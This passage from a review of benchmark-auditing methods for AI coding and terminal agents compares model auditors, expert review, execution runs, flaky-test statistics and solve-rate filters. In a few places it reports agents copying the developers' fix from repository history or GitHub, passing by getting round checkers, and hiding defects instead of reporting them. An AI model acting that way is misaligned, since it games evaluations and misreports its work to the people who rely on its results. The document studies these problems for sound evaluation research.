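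A convincing finding can still be wrong. In one task, the agent had to fill in sources for 20 image and language models, preferring official sites. ABA reported that for one model, the checker accepted only the address of a personal copy of the model's repository, so an agent that followed the instruction would fail. The argument was detailed and cited the relevant lines, but the human reviewer disagreed with it.

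Other audits suggest a similar level of reliability. The workflow behind the Terminal-Bench repairs had a precision of 57.1% and a recall of 71.4% against the final release, even though it had helped to produce that release. Buchanan and colleagues then tried it on 34 tasks from another collection and had people review all of them. The workflow flagged 14 tasks, and the reviewers confirmed 12. The reviewers also found defects it had missed, such as a wrong reference answer and a grader whose results varied between runs. In Dan and colleagues' project, two audits flagged 200 tasks, and engineers rejected the flags on 45 of them. More than half of the rejected flags claimed that the instruction leaked the solution.

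*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies several filters after a model's first reading of the grading code. The model read the code for 82 tasks and reported 723 possible defects. A second model, told to reject any finding it doubted, kept 158. The researchers turned 70 findings into test solutions and ran them through the real graders, which confirmed 36 findings and refuted two. One run failed, and 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks in the researchers' environment.

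Of the findings the second model rejected, 83% described an intended feature as a defect or exaggerated its importance, while only 4% invented numbers or misread the code. The first model usually described the code correctly but was too quick to call it a defect. Running a counterexample can show whether a checker accepts a solution, but someone still has to decide whether that solution is bad.

### Deleting tasks on the auditor's word

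Suppose a team with 1,000 coding tasks deletes every task with a major finding and skips the review. At ABA's rate for coding, it would delete 141 tasks. If 73% of the flags are right, 103 of those would be defective and 38 would be sound. If the auditor finds two-thirds of the defective tasks, about 51 defective tasks would remain.

The share of defective tasks would then fall from about 15% to 6%. This estimate is rough because it treats each finding as one task and takes precision and recall from different benchmarks and modes. At the 58.3% precision from Terminal-Bench 2, the team would delete 59 sound tasks. If partly correct findings also justify deletion, the team would delete about 41 sound tasks at the Terminal-Bench 2 rate (70.8%), or about 13 at the rate from the 56 hand-checked findings (91%).

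Losing 38 sound tasks may be acceptable for a team that can generate thousands, but it would do much more harm to a benchmark of 89 hand-made tasks. The wrongly deleted tasks also may not be random. If models tend to mistake a field's unwritten conventions for missing information, deletion will remove the tasks that require the most specialised knowledge.

None of these teams recommends deleting tasks this way. Tu and colleagues designed BenchGuard to give experts findings with evidence, and they want a person to approve every repair. Buchanan and colleagues let their agents propose changes but leave the decision to the maintainers. Wang and colleagues call ABA "a useful tool, not an oracle" and point out that people could use its flags to remove inconvenient tasks and inflate their scores. They published the evidence for every finding so that others can dispute the findings.

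Experts can also save many tasks that would otherwise be deleted. The ScienceAgentBench task with the wrong data file needs only a different file name in its instruction. The BIXBench task that drops KL3 and WL3 is harder to repair, because its makers could either mention the exclusion in the instruction or put the samples back and recompute the answer. A model can flag the conflict between the instruction and the solution, but choosing between the two repairs requires someone who knows why the samples were dropped.

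## The case for expert human review

Choosing between two repairs for that BIXBench task seems to call for human judgement, as do many other decisions. Someone also has to decide whether a request makes sense, whether every step in it is necessary, and whether a stranger could understand it without guessing. Advocates of expert review argue that neither running the task nor asking a model can settle these questions.

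A run records the results of an agent's commands. It can show that the result meets a standard, but somebody has to choose the standard first. Suppose the task is to calculate the average length of the town names in a rainfall table. Every command will succeed and the answer will be correct, but the log won't show that the answer is of no interest to anyone.

A model might well flag such a task, but that is only a judgement, and researchers usually test a model's judgements by comparing them with those of experts. Tu and colleagues did this with BenchGuard. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tested two models at detecting overly specific tests and took all their examples of such tests from human audits. Without expert judgements on at least a sample of the new tasks, a benchmark's makers don't know how far to trust a model's approval of them.

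### What reviewers looked for in SW-A²-Bench

Chen and colleagues had experts review the SW-A²-Bench tasks after the dry runs, using criteria listed in an appendix. A single-repository task must be meaningful, which includes being understandable without "hidden assumptions". Reviewers reject tasks that have incompatible goals, have several equally plausible readings, or look like by-products of automatic generation.

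The task must also depend on the repository, a criterion described as "necessity, not mere relevance". Reviewers ask whether somebody could solve it in much the same way without the repository, and whether it exercises one of the repository's core skills. For the second question, they can consult a list of 127 skills that experts had already compiled for the 35 repositories. A skill has to be a main function that a user could call on its own, such as segmenting an image. Reading a file or parsing JSON doesn't count.

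A chain must also meet three conditions: its repositories must play complementary roles, the data must flow traceably from one step to the next, and every step must be necessary. Each of the invented tasks below would run without an error but fail one of these conditions.

| Criterion | Invented task | Reason to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful | Use RapidFuzz to compare every town name with the word "purple" and save the highest score | Nobody has a use for the score |
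| Depends on the repository | Use RapidFuzz to find out whether two lists of towns are identical | A line of ordinary code does the same |
| Complementary roles | Read page one of a scanned report with Tesseract, then read page two with EasyOCR and append the text to the same file | Both programs recognise text in images, so either could read both pages |
| Traceable data flow | Extract the rainfall table with camelot, then calculate the molar mass of water with chemlib | The second step uses nothing from the first |
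| No removable step | Extract a table with camelot, merge misspelt towns with RapidFuzz and publish the result with bottle, when the table has no misspelt towns | RapidFuzz returns the table unchanged |

An execution audit would approve all five. Their faults are blatant, so a current model with the criteria in its prompt would probably reject all five. The five cases therefore don't show that the reviewer has to be human.

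The original rainfall task is a harder case because other programs also extract tables from PDFs, and an agent can pass without using camelot. Reviewers are supposed to reject a task if many unrelated tools could replace the repository without changing what the task is about. Under this rule, a strict reviewer could reject nearly everything built on a general-purpose library, while a lenient one would accept this task because extracting tables is what camelot is for.

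Automation can do part of the work of finding removable steps. The makers could skip each step in turn and see whether the checker still passes, much as the CrossSWE team left out one patch at a time. But if RapidFuzz corrects only one name in a table of 500, skipping it changes the result, so the step isn't strictly removable. A person still has to decide whether such a small contribution justifies keeping the step.

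Chen and colleagues don't report how many people reviewed the tasks or how often they agreed, so readers can't tell how consistently the reviewers applied criteria that leave this much room for judgement.

### Having people carry out the tasks

*GitTaskBench* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a step called completeness verification, in which experts follow each repository's documentation and perform the tasks exactly as an agent would. Every task must succeed, and its output must meet all the requirements.

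The experts also check that dependency lists and configuration files are present and that anyone can download the necessary data and trained models. If a file is behind a login, or the instructions exist only on another website, the team downloads the file or copies the instructions into the README. Because the experts start from what a newcomer would have, they catch faults that an agent could easily miss when working in a container with much already installed.

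Tasks were included only if people had completed them, so the 100% success rate doesn't show how many proposals failed. The best system in the original experiments solved 48.15% of the tasks. Impossible tasks are unlikely to explain the rest, because people had completed all of them. Ni and colleagues attribute more than half of the failures to seemingly mundane work such as setting up the environment.

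Five computer scientists with PhDs validated these tasks, and the benchmark is mostly handmade. Anyone who helped choose a task knows what it should produce, so success by someone who had no part in choosing it would be better evidence that the instruction is complete.

People needed 1.34 hours per task on average and up to three hours for the longest. One pass through the 54 tasks therefore takes about 72 hours. At the same rate, the 522 tasks in SW-A²-Bench would take about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work for one person, although its simpler tasks might go faster.

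### What reviewers find after a successful run

Human review removes many tasks that have already passed execution checks. For *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of mobile app repairs, reviewers excluded 134 (24.8%) of the 541 tasks that had passed, mainly because the description was too vague or the tests were inadequate. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) hired 68 annotators, assigned two to each task, and kept 1,632 of 2,456 candidates.

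The largest early review campaign produced SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks after passing a qualifying test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers independently reviewed each task and rated the severity of problems in its description and in its tests from 0 to 3.

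OpenAI used the most severe of the three reviewers' ratings, so one serious objection was enough to remove a task. This rule and other reported problems eliminated 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers flagged the description in 38.3% of all tasks and the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI expected to lose some sound tasks but accepted this in order to be confident in the rest.

One faulty task came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The hidden test required the function to issue a warning with the exact wording the developers had settled on in a discussion that the agent couldn't see.

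### What the reviewers missed

In February 2026, OpenAI published its audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any problem they reported. The reviewers found material issues in 59.4% of the tasks. The tests enforced details of one implementation in 35.5% of tasks and checked functions that the description didn't mention in 18.8%. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

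In one task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the developers' patch fixed three bugs in a root-finding function. The task described only one, but the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

The percentages come to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500. The audit didn't cover 362 of those tasks, so the share for the whole set could be higher. But the share with the same flaws can't be near 59.4%, because o3 regularly solved those 362, and it would rarely solve a task whose tests reject most correct repairs.

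All three reviewers in 2024 must have considered each of these 82 tasks acceptable. They weren't necessarily experts in the projects, although OpenAI gave them time to learn the code. Perhaps more importantly, they had to imagine correct repairs that differed from the one they were shown. By 2026, there were 64 attempts by o3 at every task, and it is much easier to recognise a reasonable repair that fails than to invent one.

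The reviewers also underestimated how long the tasks would take, according to METR findings reported by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. But tasks with longer estimates involved larger changes to the code, so the estimates ranked the tasks by difficulty in a sensible order.

### Two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro

After this audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, for which the company Scale AI had tried to prevent these faults by using people throughout (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). Engineers built the containers. People rewrote the problem descriptions and added requirements covering what the tests expected. Where necessary, they also gave the names of classes and functions, which should prevent faults like the one with `get_annotation`. Reviewers then removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

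OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in July 2026. An automatic filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways.

In the first review, agents investigated each task several times. They could search the repository, run tests and examine failed attempts. This helped them tell whether a detail was really missing or whether an agent could learn it from nearby code. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement that 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) were broken.

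In the second, five trained engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the developers' patch before looking at the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken. Combining the two results, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The engineers' judgements overlapped with the agents' fault categories in 74% of cases. The largest difference was over tests that check too little, which the engineers chose as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The engineers were also more likely to find several faults in one task.

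It is less clear whether the two reviews rejected the same tasks. Both covered the same 286, so they must have rejected at least 163 tasks in common (200 + 249 − 286) and at most 200. They therefore gave the same verdict on between 163 and 237 tasks, or 57% to 83%. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, criticises OpenAI for publishing the overall finding without the labels for individual tasks, which would show how often the reviews agreed. OpenAI did release its reviewers' annotations in 2024.

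The engineers may also have been primed to find faults, because they saw only tasks that the filter had flagged. Including some unflagged tasks without telling them would have shown how often they found fault with ordinary tasks. It would also have shown how much the filter missed, since neither review covered the other 445 tasks.

Even so, 249 broken tasks are hard to explain away in a benchmark whose makers said that people had verified every task. Scale AI doesn't seem to have published a direct reply. Other people's repairs are further evidence of faulty tasks. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, whose makers collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests were too narrow.

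### How often experts agree

Reviewers can agree on most tasks and still disagree about which ones are faulty. In *VADE* (2026), which describes a system for generating agents' tasks from professional sources, two reviewers examined 186 finance tasks. One found a substantive problem in 14 tasks and the other in five, but only four tasks were on both lists.

The two reviewers agreed on 94.1% of the tasks, but they would have agreed on about 90.2% if each had flagged as many tasks as they actually did, but at random, because both approved nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.941 − 0.902) / (1 − 0.902) ≈ 0.40. With only the second reviewer, the makers would have kept ten tasks in which the first saw a serious problem.

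*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) reports a much higher kappa, 0.928. High agreement is to be expected, though, because two authors reviewed only the tasks on which the original annotators had agreed.

Some teams discuss difficult cases instead of measuring agreement. Fourteen reviewers worked on Harbor-Index, a selection of tasks from existing benchmarks. After a first screening left more than 110 tasks, three senior reviewers chose 100. At least two senior reviewers then re-examined each one using the records of agents' attempts. They repaired some and removed others, leaving 82. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) gives no agreement figure, because the method changed during the work and the number of reviewers varied by task. This may well be a good way to improve tasks, but outsiders can't tell how much the result depends on which reviewers took part.

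Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that models can handle the clear cases. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol only what the agent is told and the tests, and flagged a task when both models labelled it overspecified. This method flagged 65 of 67 tasks whose tests all three of OpenAI's 2024 reviewers had criticised. It also flagged 35 of 45 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that people later repaired for narrow tests, but only four of 94 that both reviewers and agents had treated as fine.

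Most of those labels come from tasks on which people were unanimous, so the test leaves out many doubtful tasks. Experts are needed most for the doubtful tasks, but they are less likely to agree about them. It therefore makes sense to use models as a first screen and have experts check what they flag, as *VADE* recommends, provided that experts also see a sample of what the models approve.

### Tasks written for the purpose

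OpenAI went further after its second audit, withdrawing its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and calling for new benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically to test models. Unlike a developer writing for colleagues, someone who writes a task from scratch can decide what it should measure and design all its parts to measure that.

DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, has 113 original tasks on 91 repositories in five programming languages, according to Epoch AI. The solutions were never submitted to the projects, so models are less likely to have seen them. Each checker was written by hand to test what the software does, without requiring a particular implementation.

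Datacurve also audited SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports Datacurve's claim that the older benchmark's checkers incorrectly graded about a third of the attempts Datacurve reviewed. Datacurve has a commercial interest in the comparison.

The main drawback of expert review is the amount of skilled work it takes. For *SWE-Cycle* (2026), three full-time professionals checked the verdicts of an automatic judge and averaged one task per hour. If reviewing a benchmark task takes about as long, the 5,097 reviews behind SWE-bench Verified would have taken one full-time reviewer nearly two and a half years, and the 1,430 reviews in the SWE-Bench Pro audit about eight months. At an assumed $60 an hour, five reviews of one task cost $300, or 500 times as much as a static audit with ABA. These estimates cover only reviewing, and writing a good task with its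 solution and checker presumably takes much longer.

High costs keep these benchmarks small. If a model solves half of 113 tasks, the 95% margin of error from the choice of tasks alone is about nine percentage points. With 522 equally sound tasks, it would be about four.

Handwritten benchmark tasks also have faults. The 28 revised tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which is handmade, make up 31% of the benchmark, about the same as OpenAI's estimate for SWE-Bench Pro. The similarity may be a coincidence, since some of the 28 had only drifted over time and the two audits used different standards. Still, the figures give little reason to expect that expert authors can produce sound tasks without running them and having outsiders review them.

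Suitable experts would be even harder to find for tasks that chain several repositories. If a task starts with AiZynthFinder's plan for making a compound and ends with moviepy turning that plan into a video, it needs an author who understands both chemistry and video editing, or two people who write it together.

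## What a successful or failed run proves

Somebody will probably run a chain like that before release, whoever writes it, but the four views differ on how much the result should count. Advocates of the execution audit consider a completed run the best evidence that a task works. People who mine developers' changes also want a working solution, but from someone who wasn't trying to make a benchmark. Those who compare a task's parts or rely on experts treat a completed run as a minimum requirement.

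A successful run proves that an agent with the information it was given found one way to reach an accepted result, in that environment on that day. A failed run doesn't prove that the task can't be solved, because the agent may not have been good enough.

### What the auditing agent knew

The auditing agent in SW-A²-Bench works from the full list of steps, but a tested agent may get only the overall goal. Suppose the instruction for the rainfall chain is "publish a clean rainfall table". The auditing agent is told in step 2 to merge misspelt town names with RapidFuzz. A tested agent would have to guess that "clean" means this, and the audit doesn't show that it could.

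*CLI-Universe* (2026) describes a pipeline for training tasks that tests how much a hint matters. Each task has an internal hint with the key steps and expected intermediate results. One agent tries the task with the hint and another tries it without. The pipeline keeps the task only if the agent with the hint succeeds and the other fails.

This removes easy tasks, as intended, but it also keeps tasks with gaps in their specifications. If the hint mentioned millimetres and the instruction didn't, the agent with the hint would pass and the other would fail. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates have such a gap, and agents without the hint solve 54 of the other 90. If the hint always works, the filter keeps the 10 flawed tasks and 36 sound ones, so the flawed share rises from 10% to 22%. The pipeline reviews each specification for clarity beforehand, which should keep the starting share low.

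An agent can also solve a task using information from its training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the release history of Django, the web framework. An audit by GPT-5.2 would have approved this task, although an agent without that memory would have had little chance of solving it.

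*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), reports that agents with an unrestricted command line could find the developers' fix in the container's copy of the repository history or download it from GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub's addresses. A successful run from before that change doesn't prove that the task can be solved after it, because the agent may have copied the fix.

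### Repairs that stay in the log

The auditing agent may correct a path or install a package, and so complete a slightly different task from the one it received. If the makers then release the original task, tested agents will get a version that nobody has run.

The prompt printed by Chen and colleagues requires the agent's report to contain only information about the execution and to leave out the fields that define the task. A corrected path therefore appears in the report's list of commands and explanations, but the task record keeps the wrong path until somebody copies the correction across, which is easy to overlook. Skipping this step hardly matters for a renamed column, which any competent agent can fix, but it matters a great deal for a missing package if the released container has no internet access.

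Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by repairing the task package itself and then repeating the checks, so their 3,222 repaired tasks ran in their final form. But an agent told to make the checks pass could weaken the checker or drop a difficult requirement, so somebody should compare the repaired task with the original idea.

### One model in several roles

In many pipelines, one language model could write the task, carry it out and draft the checker, so a single misreading can affect all three. Suppose a task uses a rainfall table that lists Norton and Morton, which are different towns. The model takes one name for a misspelling, merges the two towns, and writes a checker that expects 12 towns instead of 13. The run succeeds despite the error, and another run by the same model probably would too. Ten successes by one model are therefore much weaker evidence than ten by people or models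 that make different mistakes.

*CLI-Universe* uses separate agents to write the tests and the solution, and neither sees the other's work. This prevents one from copying the other's mistakes, but agents built on the same model could still make the same mistake independently.

Running new tests against a solution written by someone else is more informative. The *CLI-Universe* pipeline wrote new tests for existing Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, and the official solutions passed them on 91% of the tasks sampled. In the other 9%, either the new tests or the official solution must have been wrong, or the two reflected different readings of the task. Because this check needs an outside solution, it suits tasks built from developers' changes but not newly invented chains.

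### Unstable tests

A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on another with the same code, for example because it depends on timing or a random number. If a task contains one, a single successful run may have been luck.

Researchers find flaky tests by running them repeatedly. *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) describes a dataset in which 280 of 8,574 tests (3.3%) gave mixed results over 100 runs each. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) describes another dataset, built by running each of 23 projects' tests 10,000 times, in which 802 of 21,661 tests (3.7%) were flaky. The paper warns that smaller numbers of runs miss many tests that rarely fail.

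*A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) also used 10,000 runs on each of 23 releases of the quantum-computing package Qiskit Terra, and says that even this large a sample can't guarantee finding every flaky test. It kept the order of the tests fixed, whereas other studies shuffle the order and find a partly different set of flaky tests.

A test that fails one time in ten has to be run 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. Benchmark makers usually run each task far fewer times. SWE-Bench++ runs the developers' solution three times, and BeyondSWE runs its tests five times. Such a test would pass all three runs with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and all five with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

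Five runs would almost never expose a test that randomly fails once in 1,000 runs. But these failures add up across a task, because an agent normally has to pass every test. SWE-bench tasks have a median of 51 regression tests. If a task had 51 tests that each failed this often, independently of one another, about 5% of correct solutions would be rejected.

### Environments that change

A task can also stop working after a sound audit. Wang and colleagues, who built the ABA auditing system, list the problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 repaired. One task relied on a YouTube video, which the maintainers have since copied into the container. Another task's reference solution broke when the Protein Data Bank, a public database of protein structures, changed how it represented part of a protein. A third task's reference solution failed because an outdated package index pointed to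 files that were no longer there.

In a fourth task, the tests downloaded examples of malicious code from GitHub every time they ran, so a correct solution could fail if GitHub was unavailable. The maintainers' changes left this download in place.

Whether a run succeeds also depends on the computer. The maintainers doubled the memory for one task from 4 to 8 GB because the task ran out while unpacking a package. CAIS gave each SWE-Bench Pro task 16 GB of memory, eight processors and up to 100 minutes for the agent. A successful run on that machine doesn't prove that the task can be solved with a quarter of the memory.

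Makers can deal with most of this by freezing the environment and publishing the hardware requirements. If a task must use a live website, they need to repeat the run regularly, because a success shows that the task can be solved only until the site next changes.

### How much a failure tells

If a run succeeds and the checker is right to accept it, the run proves that the task could be solved in that environment, but no number of failed runs can prove that it couldn't.

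If an agent solves a sound task on 20% of its tries, it will fail five times in a row with probability 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. The probability that it fails every try drops below 5% only at fourteen tries.

Even then, 5% isn't the probability that the task is sound. For that, one also needs to know how common infeasible tasks are. If a fifth of all tasks are infeasible, and the agent has a 20% success rate on each of the others, the probability that a task is infeasible after five failures is

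0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.33) ≈ 0.43.

So after five failures in a row, the task is still more likely to be feasible than not. The table shows the results for stronger and weaker agents, again assuming that a fifth of the tasks are infeasible.

| Success rate on sound tasks | Chance of five straight failures on a sound task | Probability of infeasibility after 5 failures | After 14 failures | Failures needed to bring the chance below 5% |
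|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 89% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 43% | 85% | 14 |
| 5% | 77% | 24% | 34% | 59 |

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so repeated failure is weaker evidence that a task is infeasible than the agent's average success rate would suggest. Suppose the agent solves half of the sound tasks 80% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, for an average of 42.5%. Almost all the sound tasks that it fails 14 times in a row will be hard ones, and the probability that a task with 14 failures and no successes is infeasible is only about 51%.

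Whether a model fails a task also depends on the software around it. On SWE-Bench Pro, CAIS found that GPT-5.4-mini solved 38.3% of the tasks with Terminus-2, a simple program that gives it a command line, and 50.7% with OpenAI's Codex CLI. Of the 731 tasks, the model must therefore have solved at least 90 with Codex CLI that it failed with Terminus-2. Rerunning the same model in Terminus-2 would be a poor way to find out that these tasks can be solved.

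For some tasks, a program can prove that no solution exists. *Anchor* (2026) describes a generator for planning tasks with constraints such as limited manufacturing capacity. The generator turns a set of constraints into a task only after a mathematical solver finds a valid end state. To get 300 tasks, the generator discarded 732 sets, 457 of them at the solver stage, and solving took about two seconds per accepted task.

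The generator discarded 253 sets to get 50 easy tasks and 236 to get 84 hard ones, so easy tasks can start out impossible too. This method won't work for most chains of repositories, because conditions such as whether camelot will read a particular PDF can't be written as a set of equations.

### Filtering by solve rate

Many teams discard any task that their chosen agents can't solve. This removes infeasible tasks, but it also removes sound tasks that are hard.

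Suppose a benchmark's makers start with 100 tasks, of which 20 are infeasible, 40 are easy and 40 are hard. As in the mixed example, an agent's success rate is 80% on easy tasks and 5% on hard ones. The agent gets five tries at each task, and the makers keep the tasks it solves at least once. They keep all or nearly all of the easy tasks but only about nine of the hard ones. This removes every infeasible task, but about 31 of the 51 discarded tasks were feasible. Easy tasks now make up more than four-fifths of the benchmark instead of half. With 16 tries per task, the makers would still lose about 18 hard tasks.

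Gandhi and colleagues give o3 16 tries at each task, and for about half of the tasks they keep, every try succeeded. This is fine for training small models, which was their purpose, but it would make a poor test for a stronger model. Their method has an advantage over the SW-A²-Bench audit because o3 never sees the hidden notes on the correct answer, so a success is evidence that an agent can solve the task from what it is given.

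*Drift-Bench* (2026) is stricter and keeps only tasks that at least two of three older models solved. The three models solved 29%, 26% and 41% of its operating-system tasks. Each kept task accounts for at least two of these successes, so the filter can have kept at most (29 + 26 + 41) / 2 = 48% of the tasks.

SW-A²-Bench deletes any single-repository task that the writing agent can't complete. This probably does little harm, since single-repository tasks are simple and few were lost. For long chains, the same rule would remove the tasks that test the most.

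Teams also draw different conclusions from low solve rates. Pan and colleagues take their model's failures as an indirect sign that their tasks are difficult. *X-Coder* (2026), which generates competitive-programming problems, instead treats a very low score by a strong model as a sign that the problem is flawed. GPT-5-High passed fewer than 20% of the test cases on 3.07% of the generated problems.

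For the older model R1-0528, the figure was 13.12%. GPT-5-High therefore did better on at least three-quarters of the problems that would have looked flawed judging by R1-0528 alone. Some of the remaining 3.07% may be sound too, and today's models could settle the question for any they solve.

The same thing has happened on a larger scale with SWE-Bench Pro, where OpenAI reports that the best models' score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A team that had kept only the tasks the earlier model solved would have discarded 76.7% of them, and a later model passes about three-quarters of those. Some of these passes may come from weak tests or remembered solutions, but hardly all.

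*Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much could be lost by filtering tasks by solve rate. Its method starts with a working task, has a model extend the reference solution, and then updates the instruction and checker to match. The new task must pass in a fresh sandbox before the next round can build on it. Over 15 rounds, the median reference solution grew from 67 to 374 lines.

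DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 90% of the tasks in the first round at least once in four tries, but only 2.5% in the fifteenth and final round. A filter that kept only the tasks it solved would have discarded 97.5% of the final round, even though every task had a working reference solution.

But this doesn't show that all those tasks were fair. The solutions became 5.6 times as long, while the instructions became only 1.4 times as long. Short instructions may have been enough, or the checkers may have come to require things that the instructions left out. Li and colleagues distinguish "oracle validity", which means that the reference solution passes, from "contract validity", which means that an agent can learn every requirement from the instruction or the workspace. The sandbox run tests only oracle validity.

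A team can at least check the tasks its filter removed by running other models on them. *AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of workplace document tasks, discards a task as too easy if all three models on a panel solve it. The discarded tasks were also easy for two models outside the panel, which solved 92% and 95% of the 102 they were given, compared with 59% and 50% of the tasks that were kept. Teams that discard tasks for being too hard could run the same check with a stronger model or a different kind of agent. Any task solved this way would be sound and could be restored, but further failures would still not show that the rest were broken.

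### Tasks that no model solves

Instead of discarding unsolved tasks, one can find out why nobody solved them. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues did this for Terminal-Bench 3 in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026), using records of 28,801 runs on 639 tasks. Of these tasks, 125 had no legitimate pass by any agent. The records included runs of the reference solution, runs in which nothing was done, and runs in which an agent was free to cheat.

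| What the records showed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution worked, and no other explanation for the failures stood out | 78 |
| The reference solution failed | 14 |
| Technical breakdowns caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| The only way to pass was to get round the checker | 4 |
| Not enough evidence to decide | 21 |

At least 62% of the unsolved tasks therefore had a working solution. This counts against Anthropic's rule of thumb that a task nobody solves is more likely broken than hard. The rule may work better for tasks that haven't been through Terminal-Bench's review.

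The 78 tasks may still be unsound. For 53 of them, the evidence is a single successful run of the reference solution. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues say that such a run doesn't show that the checker would accept other correct solutions, or that the agents failed at the part of the task that was meant to be hard. The other 25 tasks had at least two successful reference runs, but these were repeats of the same solution.

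The logs can be much more informative than the number of failures. On `iron-codex`, agents failed all 33 attempts, and the median failed attempt used about 275,000 output tokens. On `pipeline-tied-weights`, all 18 attempts broke down for technical reasons before any real work began. Both tasks have a success rate of zero, but only the `iron-codex` failures are any evidence about the agents' abilities.

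Success rates were also a poor guide to faults in the tasks that reviewers rejected. Agents passed ambiguous tasks 17% of the time on average and broken or unstable ones 18%, about what one would expect for sound but difficult tasks. The rate was 41% for tasks whose checkers could be cheated, so a filter for very low rates alone would have missed many of them.

*WebForge* (2026), a benchmark of web browser tasks, includes 107 that none of 14 model configurations solved. The team regards these as its hardest tasks, and 69 of them belong to the most difficult of three levels. But 15 belong to the easiest level, where an average of 10.4 configurations solved each task. Those 15 must differ from the other easy tasks in some important way, so they are the obvious place to start looking for defects.

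OpenAI's reviewers found no material problems in 56 of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently. Discarding every task with inconsistent results would therefore have removed many that looked sound.

Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose an experiment that could help tell whether an agent fails because the instruction lacks information or because the task is hard. The agent would try the same task repeatedly under the same conditions, getting a little more help each time from hints chosen in advance. If one small fact turned failure into success, the instruction had probably left something out, but if the agent needed most of the solution, the task was probably hard. The researchers haven't run the experiment yet, but it should be more informative than *CLI-Universe*'s single hint, which gives away the main steps all at once.

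### What runs add to reading

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether running a task adds enough to a comparison of its parts to justify the effort. On eight benchmarks, the average share of tasks in which ABA found a major issue was 8.5 percentage points higher in trajectory mode than in static mode, where it reads only the task files. The share with only minor issues was 2.4 points lower.

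Reading the files alone flagged an average of 53% of the major issues found from the trajectories, with a range of 29% to 63% across benchmarks. Environment changes and files left over from earlier work showed up only in the trajectories, while ambiguous descriptions and leaked tests were easier to see in the files. Some of the disagreement between the two modes may be ordinary variation, since a model that reads the same task twice won't always report the same problems.

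To check whether the auditor blames the task whenever it sees an agent fail, Wang and colleagues separated the tasks that agents had passed from those they had failed. On most of the benchmarks, the auditor flagged about as many or more of the passed tasks when it had the agents' trajectories as when it didn't. The additional findings therefore can't all result from blaming tasks for failed runs.

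These trajectories came from agents that were trying to solve the tasks. In an execution audit, the agent already knows the steps and is looking for faults, so the audit is good at finding a missing file but much less likely to reveal that an instruction is confusing. Task makers could get both kinds of evidence by also having an agent attempt the task once with only the released instruction and environment, then reading the log whether or not it succeeds.

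### Planting known defects

Successful and failed runs don't show what proportion of defective tasks an execution audit catches, because nobody has a complete list of the defects. Wang and colleagues say such lists are extremely scarce because the experts who could make them are usually the ones who wrote the benchmark and overlooked its defects.

A team could test how well an execution audit detects defective tasks by creating the defects itself. It could take 150 tasks that outsiders had solved from the instruction alone and damage 50 of them, for example by deleting an input file, introducing a version conflict or changing the units in the checker. It would then shuffle all 150 and have them checked by an execution audit, a model that only reads the files, and a group of experts, without disclosing how many were defective. The results would show how many defects each method caught and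 how many sound tasks it wrongly rejected.

Fifty planted defects would be enough for a rough answer. If an audit caught 40 of them, the 95% interval for its detection rate would run from about 67% to 89%. Comparing the methods on each type of defect would require more planted defects, since an audit might catch every missing file and none of the changed units. Matter's experiments with unobtainable packages were a small version of this test for one type of defect, and they showed that agents often hid the defect instead of reporting it.

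Planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones, so the team should also include the original versions of tasks that somebody has since repaired. Shi and colleagues' 3,222 repaired tasks would be a good source. But those faults were found because a run failed, which would favour the execution audit. A fair comparison would also need faults that readers and experts found in tasks that ran without trouble, such as the unmentioned samples in BIXBench.

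## Whether the checker measures what the task asks

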